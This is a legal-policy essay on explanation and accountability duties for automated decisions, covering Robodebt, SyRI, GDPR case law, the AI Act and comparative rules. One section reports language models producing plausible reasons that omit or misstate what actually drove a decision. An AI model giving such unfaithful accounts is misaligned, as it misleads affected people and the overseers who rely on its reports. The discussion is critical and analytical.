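The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that Beach quotes, found that in late 2014 lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy advised that the legislation required actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be consistent with it. It also found that the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it.

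In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system and concluded that it complied with law and policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled the policy department while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission. The commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated. The scheme ended soon after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

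By then, people who had received demands were suing as a group. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt decision invalid if it relied solely on averaging, with no other evidence suggesting that the person had earned a constant income. The judge called it fundamental that the state should have a proper legal basis before it tells citizens they owe it money. He stressed that many of the people who received demands were vulnerable and poorly placed to check the claims.

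He also saw little evidence that senior officials had known the system was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made public documents that allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew of the unlawfulness or was recklessly indifferent to it. The government settled, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. In June 2026 Beach approved a payment of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million from 2021. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the debt claim had materially contributed to the death.

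Robodebt's method of dividing annual income by 26 was easy to understand, unlike the workings of a machine-learned model. The demands lacked warrant because the evidence did not support them and the statute did not permit them, and the courts could establish both without any law about AI. Accountability failed because the tribunal could overturn a debt but its rulings did not stop the policy, and because the Ombudsman depended on what officials told him.

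Many of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address these weaknesses. It wanted senior officials to learn of significant tribunal rulings and departments to have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review for those affected and explanations in plain language. It also recommended giving independent experts access to the algorithms and having a body audit such systems. The commission evidently did not trust the general law to prevent another scheme like Robodebt, even though that law was enough to condemn it.

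### Houston and The Hague

The school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers with a statistical model that compared their pupils' test results with predicted results, and it treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. A private company kept the model's code secret. The district said it could not readily correct one teacher's score, because a new calculation might change everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers argued that they had no way to check their scores, and a federal court allowed that claim to go to trial under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which dates from 1868. A teacher with a legal interest in keeping her job was entitled to a fair chance to show that the case for dismissing her was mistaken, and she could not do that when nobody outside the company could reproduce her score.

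The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. This is consistent with its other conclusion, since a model may have enough connection with good teaching to be a rational policy and still be an unfair basis for dismissing a particular teacher. The court did not make the company reveal its code, because it thought the proper remedy was to abandon the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The case never went to trial, because the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

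The Dutch system SyRI combined data from different public bodies to flag residents who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court struck it down as incompatible with human rights. The court based its decision on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, which protects private life. It used data protection principles only to interpret that article. Fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, so the court could not verify that the intrusion was proportionate, and residents could not defend themselves against a flag they might never hear about. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) compares the ruling with the Robodebt litigation.

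Ng and colleagues point out that Australia has no federal human rights charter, so people challenging Robodebt could not argue as the Dutch claimants did. The main argument against Robodebt was that no statute authorised it, so the lack of a charter would have mattered a great deal if the Australian parliament had passed a law allowing averaging. A statute did authorise SyRI, but the Dutch court refused to apply that statute because it conflicted with the Convention.

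### Whether the human standard is enough

Some administrative lawyers argue that automated decisions need no explanation standard of their own, because the standard for human officials is demanding enough. Danish law, for example, compensates parents who lose earnings because they care at home for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. If a municipality refuses a parent because the illness is not serious enough, it must give the rule, the main facts and the considerations that guided its judgement. The parent can then dispute whether the illness is serious. A scan of the caseworker's brain would not be an acceptable explanation, and neither would a list of a model's weights. They conclude that an agency using software must give the same legal reasons a human official would have to give, and should not issue the decision if it can't.

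This has the advantage that agencies cannot lower the standard to whatever their software provides. It also fits Vredenburgh's view that people need the justification for a rule more than a description of the model. French law has let people ask for the criteria and weights behind automated administrative decisions. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience unpromising, because details of a system do little to explain one person's result.

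One proposal would enforce the human standard by having an official and a program each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official would then choose the better draft without knowing which one the program wrote. This would test whether the program's written reasons are as good as a person's. But the program's draft could be chosen every time even if its reasons had nothing to do with how it reached the outcome.

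*Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the existing EU duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear when officials rely on AI. Galetta and Hofmann think the reasons should disclose that the agency used an automated system, which databases it used, and how the information about the person led to the result. A caseworker's sources are usually in the file, but a program may consult a database the claimant has never heard of. If a letter tells Ana only that she has undeclared income, she cannot discover that the income belongs to another woman with the same name.

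The argument for the human standard is convincing about what counts as a good reason, but it does less to guarantee that people will get one. In England, human officials owe reasons only in certain cases, so in other cases a claimant gains nothing from holding AI to the same standard. Even a claimant who gets reasons still has to find out whether they are true.

### Where judicial review falls short

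In England, courts often perform that task through judicial review. They examine whether a public body acted lawfully and reasonably, but not normally whether it made the best choice. Sales believes judges can adapt the existing principles to automated decisions, but he is less reassuring about the procedure.

Judicial review relies on written statements, usually without cross-examination or an order to hand over documents. Courts expect the public body to explain candidly what it did and why. This works reasonably well if an official knows why she refused a claim, but an agency with an opaque system may not know. The claimant would need design documents and an expert to interpret them, yet she has to start court proceedings promptly, within three months at most. Sales suggests applying the duty of candour before proceedings begin, hearing more expert evidence, and extending the time limit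 where a system's opacity has caused the delay.

It is also unclear what the claimant must prove. English courts mostly deal with individual grievances and have no formal procedure for grouping claims that involve the same algorithm. If she challenges the whole system, she may face a test that the Supreme Court set in 2021 for unlawful policies. A general risk of unfairness does not meet that test. Sales explains that a court asks whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether it is clear from the outset that they will treat a material and identifiable number of people unlawfully.

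Robodebt would probably fail that test, because anyone could have predicted that averaging would misstate the income of people with irregular work. But suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 claims and nobody can say what the 300 have in common. The model does as much harm as a crude rule that wrongly refuses 300 seasonal workers, but its errors would be much harder to challenge. Sales's best answer is to shift the burden to the public body once there are signs of a systemic problem, so that it has to explain how its system works and what results it produces. That seems fair, since only the public body has the records, but somebody must first notice the signs.

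A successful claim creates another difficulty, because a system that treated one claimant unlawfully may have done the same to thousands of others over several years. Judges have said that the prospect of chaos will not stop them from enforcing the law, but Sales finds it hard to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy while expecting chaos. He suggests orders that give the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system. This compromise would leave people waiting for money they should already have received.

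### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give an agency reasons for any decision in seconds. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to use one in disputes over unemployment benefits. The model would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend an outcome and write the analysis. A human referee would then sign the ruling or revise it. The department expected to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

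A referee who reads 250 words a minute can read about 1,250 words in five minutes, while an hour's hearing might produce a transcript of 9,000. She could check the draft in that time, but she couldn't read enough of the transcript to know whether the draft leaves out the claimant's best evidence. Experts whom Pasquale cites warn that such an omission could be hard to correct, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

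If the referee studied the evidence, formed a view and signed the draft because it expressed that view, the written reasons are her reasons for the decision, even though she didn't write them. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted. If she signed without forming a view, the ruling contains considerations that no official weighed.

The problem is worse if one system makes the decision and another writes the letter. Galetta and Hofmann warn that software reconstructing reasons from an outcome may cite considerations it has learned to treat as legitimate when the decision depended on others. Suppose a fraud model stops Ana's housing benefit because of the district she lives in, and a language model then writes that her bank account shows unexplained deposits. Public bodies must not base decisions on irrelevant considerations, and this decision was based on her district, even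 if the deposits are real and might justify stopping the payments. The agency would have to let Ana explain the deposits and then decide again.

English courts already do not ordinarily let a public body add to or change reasons it had to give at the time of a decision, because even honest officials may rationalise once someone challenges the decision. Sales thinks the same concern applies to automated systems, but he would be somewhat more willing to accept later explanations where a system gave none at the time, since requiring immediate reasons could take away the speed that makes automation useful. He adds that judges should take particular care if the responsible official cannot explain the result herself.

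That concession is risky with language models, which can write a plausible defence of either outcome, as they did in the lending experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. A judge should therefore give little weight to how convincing the letter is. The judge would learn more from whether the agency has a record from the time of the decision, and whether the result changes when someone alters the fact the letter cites.

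Pasquale argues that in many cases accurate reasons are not enough, and a responsible person must do the thinking. He finds support in the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). A minister had to consider representations about a site that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred before deciding whether to protect it from development. The minister relied on a summary of key material. The court held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had told him, and could not simply adopt someone else's assessment. On this reasoning, a summary by a language model would not have been enough either.

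The decision depended on a statute that required the minister himself to consider the representations, so it does not establish that every official must read everything. Pasquale accepts that a minister with 700 pages of submissions need not read each one, as long as he considers the central arguments. American law supports Pasquale's position less. He thinks the requirement that agencies "articulate" an explanation suggests that someone must think, but an agency could articulate an explanation that software wrote.

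He also argues that language models merely predict words and lack the experience needed to understand what a refusal does to someone. This is a less secure basis for the duty than *Tickner*, because the point about predicting words would no longer support the duty if software came to assess evidence better than referees do. The minister in *Tickner* would still have had to decide for himself, because parliament gave him the task. Grant and colleagues' duties of consideration provide a moral argument for a similar requirement, but they don't settle whether a person must always do the considering.

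Enforcing such a duty would be difficult, since nobody can observe whether an official thought about a case. Pasquale discusses legal scholar Adam Samaha's suggestion that agencies might audit decisions for thoughtfulness, though Samaha doubts this would be easy or cheap. Records of how long officials spend on each case would provide some evidence, since a referee who signs 12 rulings an hour, each based on an hour-long hearing, has not read the transcripts.

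## What AI-specific rules require

The older duties to give reasons mostly bind public bodies, so they are little help to Ana when a bank refuses her a loan. Many newer rules on automated decisions bind companies too. They differ on which decisions need an account, how much the account must contain and whether a person has to reconsider the outcome.

### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

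In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her. Both articles bind the controller, the public or private organisation that determines why and how to use the data.

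Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. The GDPR mentions one only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no duties of its own. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation.

If Ana lived in the EU, her bank would probably rely on the contract exception. It would have to show that an automated decision was necessary for the loan contract, which would be hard to show because loan officers were reading the applications until last year.

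### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders and credit agencies can each say that the other decides, the agency because it only supplies a score and the lender because it only consults one. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

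The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so the calculation significantly affected the applicant even though the bank issued the refusal.

The court's main reason was that people would otherwise be left without an explanation. The agency would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency reached the score. Ana had the same problem when a benefits agency, a contractor and a fraud-checking company each knew only part of what had happened. The court put the duty to explain on the credit agency, which has the information, but did not settle what the lender owes.

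The test depends on what happens in practice, which makes it hard to evade but also hard for an agency to apply. Suppose an agency sells the same score for Ana to two lenders. One refuses everyone who scores below 50, while the other treats the score as one consideration among many and lends to a third of the people below 50. The agency may not know how either lender uses the score, yet it has probably made an automated decision about Ana in the first case and not in the second.

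The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the court left it to the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided one. That law requires data that are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and forbids scores based only on addresses. Similarly, the court said that any national law authorising automated decisions must require controllers to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. These are requirements of warrant, whereas Article 22 itself mostly requires accountability.

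### A refused contract of 10 euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. A court confirmed in 2019 that the agency had not done so. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which could hardly be the assessment that had lost her the contract. When CK sought enforcement of the ruling, the responsible authority, the City of Vienna, decided that the agency had told her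 enough.

CK challenged this in a Viennese court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

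The Court of Justice required a less technical explanation. CK is entitled to a concise account, which she can understand, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex. If the Viennese court confirms that the result the agency gave CK differed from the one that led to the refusal, the agency must also explain why. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, says that CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

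The court reasoned that the information is meant to let people express a view on a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without knowing the reasons for it. It therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". The ruling settled the old argument about recital 71.

The words "actually applied" matter most in the ruling, because they rule out a plausible explanation made up afterwards. The court was more lenient about what the explanation must contain, suggesting that the Viennese court might find it enough for the agency to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency told CK that she would have got the contract at another address, she would know what had made the difference, but not why the agency thought an address was a good reason to refuse anybody. In Vredenburgh's terms, she would have a causal explanation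 but not a normative one.

If the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the agency must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, and the judgment does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The court answered questions that assumed Article 22 applied, and it never discussed whether losing a €10-a-month phone contract affected CK significantly. The case is therefore not clear authority for requiring explanations of even trivial decisions, despite the small sum involved. In any case, being unable to get a phone contract from anyone could cost her far more than €10 a month.

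### The Dutch draft on explanations

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the guidance distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one. An organisation gives the general explanation without being asked, usually before it decides. This explanation covers the kinds of data the organisation may use and how much each factor counts overall. The specific explanation, available on request, includes the person's own data, the weights and intermediate scores in their case, and how the data led to the outcome.

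Under this draft, Ana would learn from the application form that the bank considers her debts and credit history. After the refusal, she could ask for the specific explanation, which would reveal the two defaults from the merged credit record. The bank would normally have a month to reply.

PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the authority knows of no technique that explains the most opaque models well enough, and that before using such a model, an organisation must establish whether it can meet its duties. Under the draft, excellent test results would not be enough for decisions under Article 22. The reason-giving account of warrant supports much the same conclusion, but the authority bases it on the duty to explain rather than on a view about good grounds.

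The authority also rejects explanations that a language model gives of itself. If a model asked for the square root of 9 answers "3" and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how it got there. The authority's position is consistent with the experiments in which models' written reasons left out what had changed their decisions.

The draft's example of bad wording is a letter telling an applicant that he was rejected because he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The recommended letter says that the amount he asked for had the greatest effect on the decision. That is clearer, but it doesn't tell him why the amount was too high or what amount the lender would have accepted.

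PPC Land also describes a Finnish case from the draft, in which a man asked for an explanation after a lender automatically refused him a loan. He learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This comparison with different data gave him no advice he could sensibly follow, but it was strong evidence of discrimination.

The consultation closed on 26 May. In a notice for that month's CPDP conference workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority said it would publish the guidance later in the year.

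### The Uber fine

The same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

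CNIL, the French regulator, which helped with the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Article 22 applied because no human took part in the decisions and a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber says that it ended these practices years ago, that a person was always involved in permanent deactivations and that drivers could dispute them. The authority found that nobody had reviewed some permanent deactivations, so the two sides dispute the facts as well as the law. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and suspensions for suspected fraud.

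There is no published finding that the ratings were inaccurate or that the drivers were innocent of fraud. A company can break Article 22 even if all its decisions were justified, because the article regulates how it makes them. The fine, about 1.85% of Uber's turnover in 2025, is also large enough to change a company's calculations, unlike a few small awards from Ana's ombudsman.

The authority also found practices like Uber's at other companies. In October 2026 it reported on 29 Dutch debt collection agencies, some of which used AI and social media to estimate whether people could pay. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), it found that some decisions were fully automated and that agencies often did not know the rules. The agencies' trade association supported human assessment of serious decisions but could not say whether the 29 agencies were typical of its members.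 Metro also reports the authority's view that a computer may never decide by itself. Article 22 is less strict because it allows exceptions for contracts, legislation and consent.

### Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires providers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

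Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check each decision. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor the system and intervene when something seems wrong, so Ana's refusal might go out without anyone reading it.

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on a listed high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is limited to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, it still applies when a human makes the final decision, so Ana could use it even if a loan officer had signed the refusal. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

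Neither article helps her yet. The EU has amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital rules. The AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

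The date for Article 86 is less clear. The European Commission's proposal moved the dates only for the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter that was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes a listed system "high-risk" is in the postponed chapter, so Ana would have trouble relying on Article 86 before December 2027.

### Whether Article 22 has changed

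In another part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would defeat Ana's argument that her bank managed well with loan officers. PPC Land reports that the Dutch government objected to parts of the package in November 2025, saying that some amendments went beyond streamlining and threatened core principles of data protection.

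No such change had become law by November 2026. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after the Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the GDPR amendments as a proposal on 10 November.

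### Rules outside the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can automate significant decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. So a British bank does not have to show that automation is necessary for the loan, but Ana keeps most of the rights she would have after a refusal in the EU. The regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted on new guidance between 31 March and 29 May.

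Quebec has always allowed automated decisions. Since September 2023, however, a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing of personal information has had to tell the person concerned, no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it. It must also tell them that they can have the information corrected, and let them present their case to an employee who can review the decision. Public bodies have a similar duty.

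Quebec's law has no threshold of significance, so a customer can ask why a shop's software refused them a $10 discount without having to show that the discount mattered. This goes further than Vredenburgh's view, under which people have no right to explanations of low-stakes decisions. The burden may be modest, since few people will ask about a discount, but the business still has to be able to answer anyone who does.

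From 1 January 2027, California's rules apply to existing uses of automated decision-making. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must describe its system before using it and generally let people opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it lets the person appeal to someone with authority to change the decision. On request, it must explain how the system processed the person's information and how it used the output, although it may leave out trade secrets. In the EU, by contrast, an authority or a court decides what a company may keep secret.

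These rules apply only to for-profit businesses above certain sizes, so they do not cover a state benefits agency. They also exempt personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers. Ana's bank would be exempt from most of them, but under the older federal law on credit it would still have to give her the reasons for its refusal.

Colorado passed a broader AI Act in 2024, and its legislature returned to the subject in 2026 with a bill, SB 26-189. The 2024 Act required organisations to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, so someone in Ana's position could complain to that office but could not sue the bank for breaking it.

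Australia requires the least. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially contribute to, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The rule does not give people a right to human review or to an explanation of their own case. Had it applied during Robodebt, the government could have complied by publishing a sentence saying that it used income data to identify overpayments, without mentioning that it averaged the data.

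| Rule | Decisions covered | Who must comply | What the person learns | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Public and private bodies | How the procedure actually applied to her data worked | Obtain human intervention, give her view, contest |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system, with significant effects she considers harmful | Public and private users of the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to a regulator; no right to human review |
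| UK, 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement, with legal or similarly significant effects | Public and private bodies | Information about the decision | Make representations, obtain human intervention, contest |
| Quebec | Exclusively automated, whatever the effects | Businesses and public bodies | That the decision was automated; on request, the data, reasons and main factors | Correct the data, put her case to someone who can review it |
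| California, from 1 January 2027 | No real human involvement, in lending, housing, education, employment or health care | Larger for-profit businesses | A notice beforehand; on request, how the system worked in her case | Opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | Made or substantially assisted by a program, with significant effects | Federal agencies and mostly larger businesses | General statements in a privacy policy | Nothing new |

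### What counts as human involvement

Most of these rules stop applying once a person is sufficiently involved, so an organisation can try to avoid them by having someone sign off on the decision. Regulators have responded by defining what that person must do. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance on how to make human intervention meaningful. An earlier draft of the guidance said that assessors must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

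The British Act treats a decision as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. It tells organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, and allows a minister to specify what counts as meaningful. California's rules are more exact. The person involved must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

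The loan officer who signs refusals without seeing the account data does not meet the Californian test, because she never analyses the information that could show the system was wrong. She would probably fail the British and Dutch tests too. In Quebec the outcome is less certain, because a court might hold that her signature means the decision was not "exclusively" automated. Article 86 of the AI Act and the Australian rule also cover decisions in which a person takes part, so her signature would not exempt the refusals.

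None of the tests expressly requires that the reviewer have enough time. They also don't cover whether the reviewer improves decisions. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not improve them.

### Consent and waiver

Ana's consent would not free the bank from all of its duties. Under the GDPR, her explicit consent lifts the prohibition on automated decisions, but the bank must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act has no exception for consent. California voids contract terms that waive privacy rights in advance, but people remain subject to the automated decision unless they opt out.

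People can also easily lose a right they must claim if they don't know about it. In a survey of 1,480 residents by the Dutch authority, cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention. Quebec reduces this problem by requiring businesses to disclose that a decision was automated. Article 22's prohibition goes further because it protects even people who have never heard of it. The Dutch authority could therefore penalise Uber for its treatment of drivers who had never complained.

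### The purposes that lawmakers and regulators state

The most common stated purpose is to let people challenge decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union called this the main purpose of the right to information in Article 15(1)(h), and the AI Act's preamble similarly says that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The Dutch authority's draft adds that explanations let people check whether an organisation has used accurate data lawfully.

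Other stated purposes concern the quality of decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment, the court said that Article 22 protects people against the particular risks of automated processing, and mentioned discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Dutch guidelines on human intervention are meant to promote thoughtful decisions and prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

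The Dutch authority also mentions benefits to organisations and to the public. People who understand which factors count are less likely to lodge hopeless objections, and the authority's draft includes a researcher's warning that distrust of automated processes can spread to government and the courts. When the authority criticised the debt collectors, its board member Katja Mur gave a reason closer to answerability, saying that a human collector must be able to account for the decision because otherwise people are completely in the dark while AI decides about them.

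Recital 11 of the GDPR says that effective protection of personal data requires "the strengthening and setting out in detail" of people's rights and of the duties of those who process their data. This wording suggests that at least some of those rights existed in a less definite form before the GDPR, though it does not say whether they came from earlier legislation or from something more basic than law.

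## Whether regulation creates the requirements or makes them visible

The GDPR's preamble is weak evidence about where people's rights come from, because lawmakers can make a new duty less controversial by presenting it as an old one. Suppose Ana's country had no rules on automated lending until January, when a statute required banks to explain each refusal within a month and let an employee reconsider it. The bank refused Ana a loan in December without explanation. Whether it wronged her depends on whether the statute created these duties or made existing ones visible.

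### Three views of one statute

On the principle view, the bank owed Ana good grounds and an answer whether or not any country had ever passed such a law, and the statute only added fines and publicity. On the creation view, the requirements exist only because regulation or convention imposes them, so the bank may have been unhelpful in December but broke no duty. On the specification view, the bank had a general duty to decide fairly and answer for the result, but until the statute, nothing had settled whether that meant a letter or a phone call, how soon Ana should hear, or whether she should hear from the bank or the supplier.

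Regulation can make a duty visible only if the duty already exists. Anyone who says that AI rules do this must therefore hold the principle view or the specification view, because on the creation view no duty existed in December. A statute can also write down a custom, but then the custom created the duty, and the same question arises about the custom. On the specification view, only the general duty becomes visible, and the one-month deadline is new.

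AI rules might also draw attention to duties that institutions neglected long before they automated. In a thesis on explanation rights, De Groot argues that the harms people attribute to AI resemble much older ones, and that explanation rules have underserved less privileged people before and after automation. This supports the view that regulation makes existing requirements visible only if those people were already entitled to something better.

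### Wrong in itself or wrong because prohibited

Lawyers distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves, such as assault, from acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them, such as driving on the right in Britain. Many rules combine the two. Endangering other drivers is wrong everywhere, but driving on the right endangers them only where people have settled on the left. A driver who keeps right there puts people at risk as well as breaking the law.

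In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, the legal philosopher John Finnis explains such rules using Thomas Aquinas's term *determinatio*, a reasonable choice among alternatives that moral principles leave open. Morality may require a state to punish burglars, for example, without fixing the sentence. Finnis also holds that a legal rule can create a new moral obligation, unless the rule is seriously unjust. If he is right, the bank had no duty in December to reply within one month rather than two, but now has a moral as well as a legal duty to do so. On the specification view, then, legislation can create duties as well as state existing ones.

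Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) offers some support for the principle view. Fuller argued that anyone who governs by rules takes on certain requirements by doing so. The rules must be general, public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They must not apply retroactively, and officials must follow them. Finnis interprets these requirements as ways of treating people as free and as fundamentally equal to their rulers. An agency that decides claims by a learned pattern nobody can state will struggle to make its rules public or clear. Robodebt's rule was clear enough, but officials used it to claim debts that the legislation did not allow.

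Fuller's requirements apply to Ana's bank only as far as lending resembles governing. They would also permit an agency to announce a clear but cruel rule and follow it faithfully. Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to a sharp knife, which is as useful to a murderer as to a surgeon. If he is right, Fuller has described what makes rules effective, and claimants need another argument that officials owe them such rules. Finnis replies that tyrants have little reason to follow their own rules when those rules get in their way. The dispute matters less for an ordinary benefits agency, which claims to treat people fairly and so can hardly reject Fuller's list.

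Raz's own account of authority fits the specification view. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authority is normally justified when following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. Suppose the bank already had reason to answer Ana promptly, but would take three months if left to itself because answering is a nuisance. It acts better on that reason by obeying the deadline. The argument also limits what regulators can justifiably demand. If the only reason for human review is to reduce mistakes, and review increases them, Raz's argument gives a bank no reason to obey a rule requiring it.

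H. L. A. Hart describes duties that arise from a group's practice and depend on neither legislation nor moral truth. According to *The Concept of Law* (1961), a social rule exists when members of a group regularly behave in a certain way, treat that behaviour as a standard and criticise people who depart from it. If loan officers have always given applicants reasons for refusals, and think badly of colleagues who don't, they have a social rule that requires reasons. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the whole worry about opaque systems to the human practice of explaining and justifying decisions.

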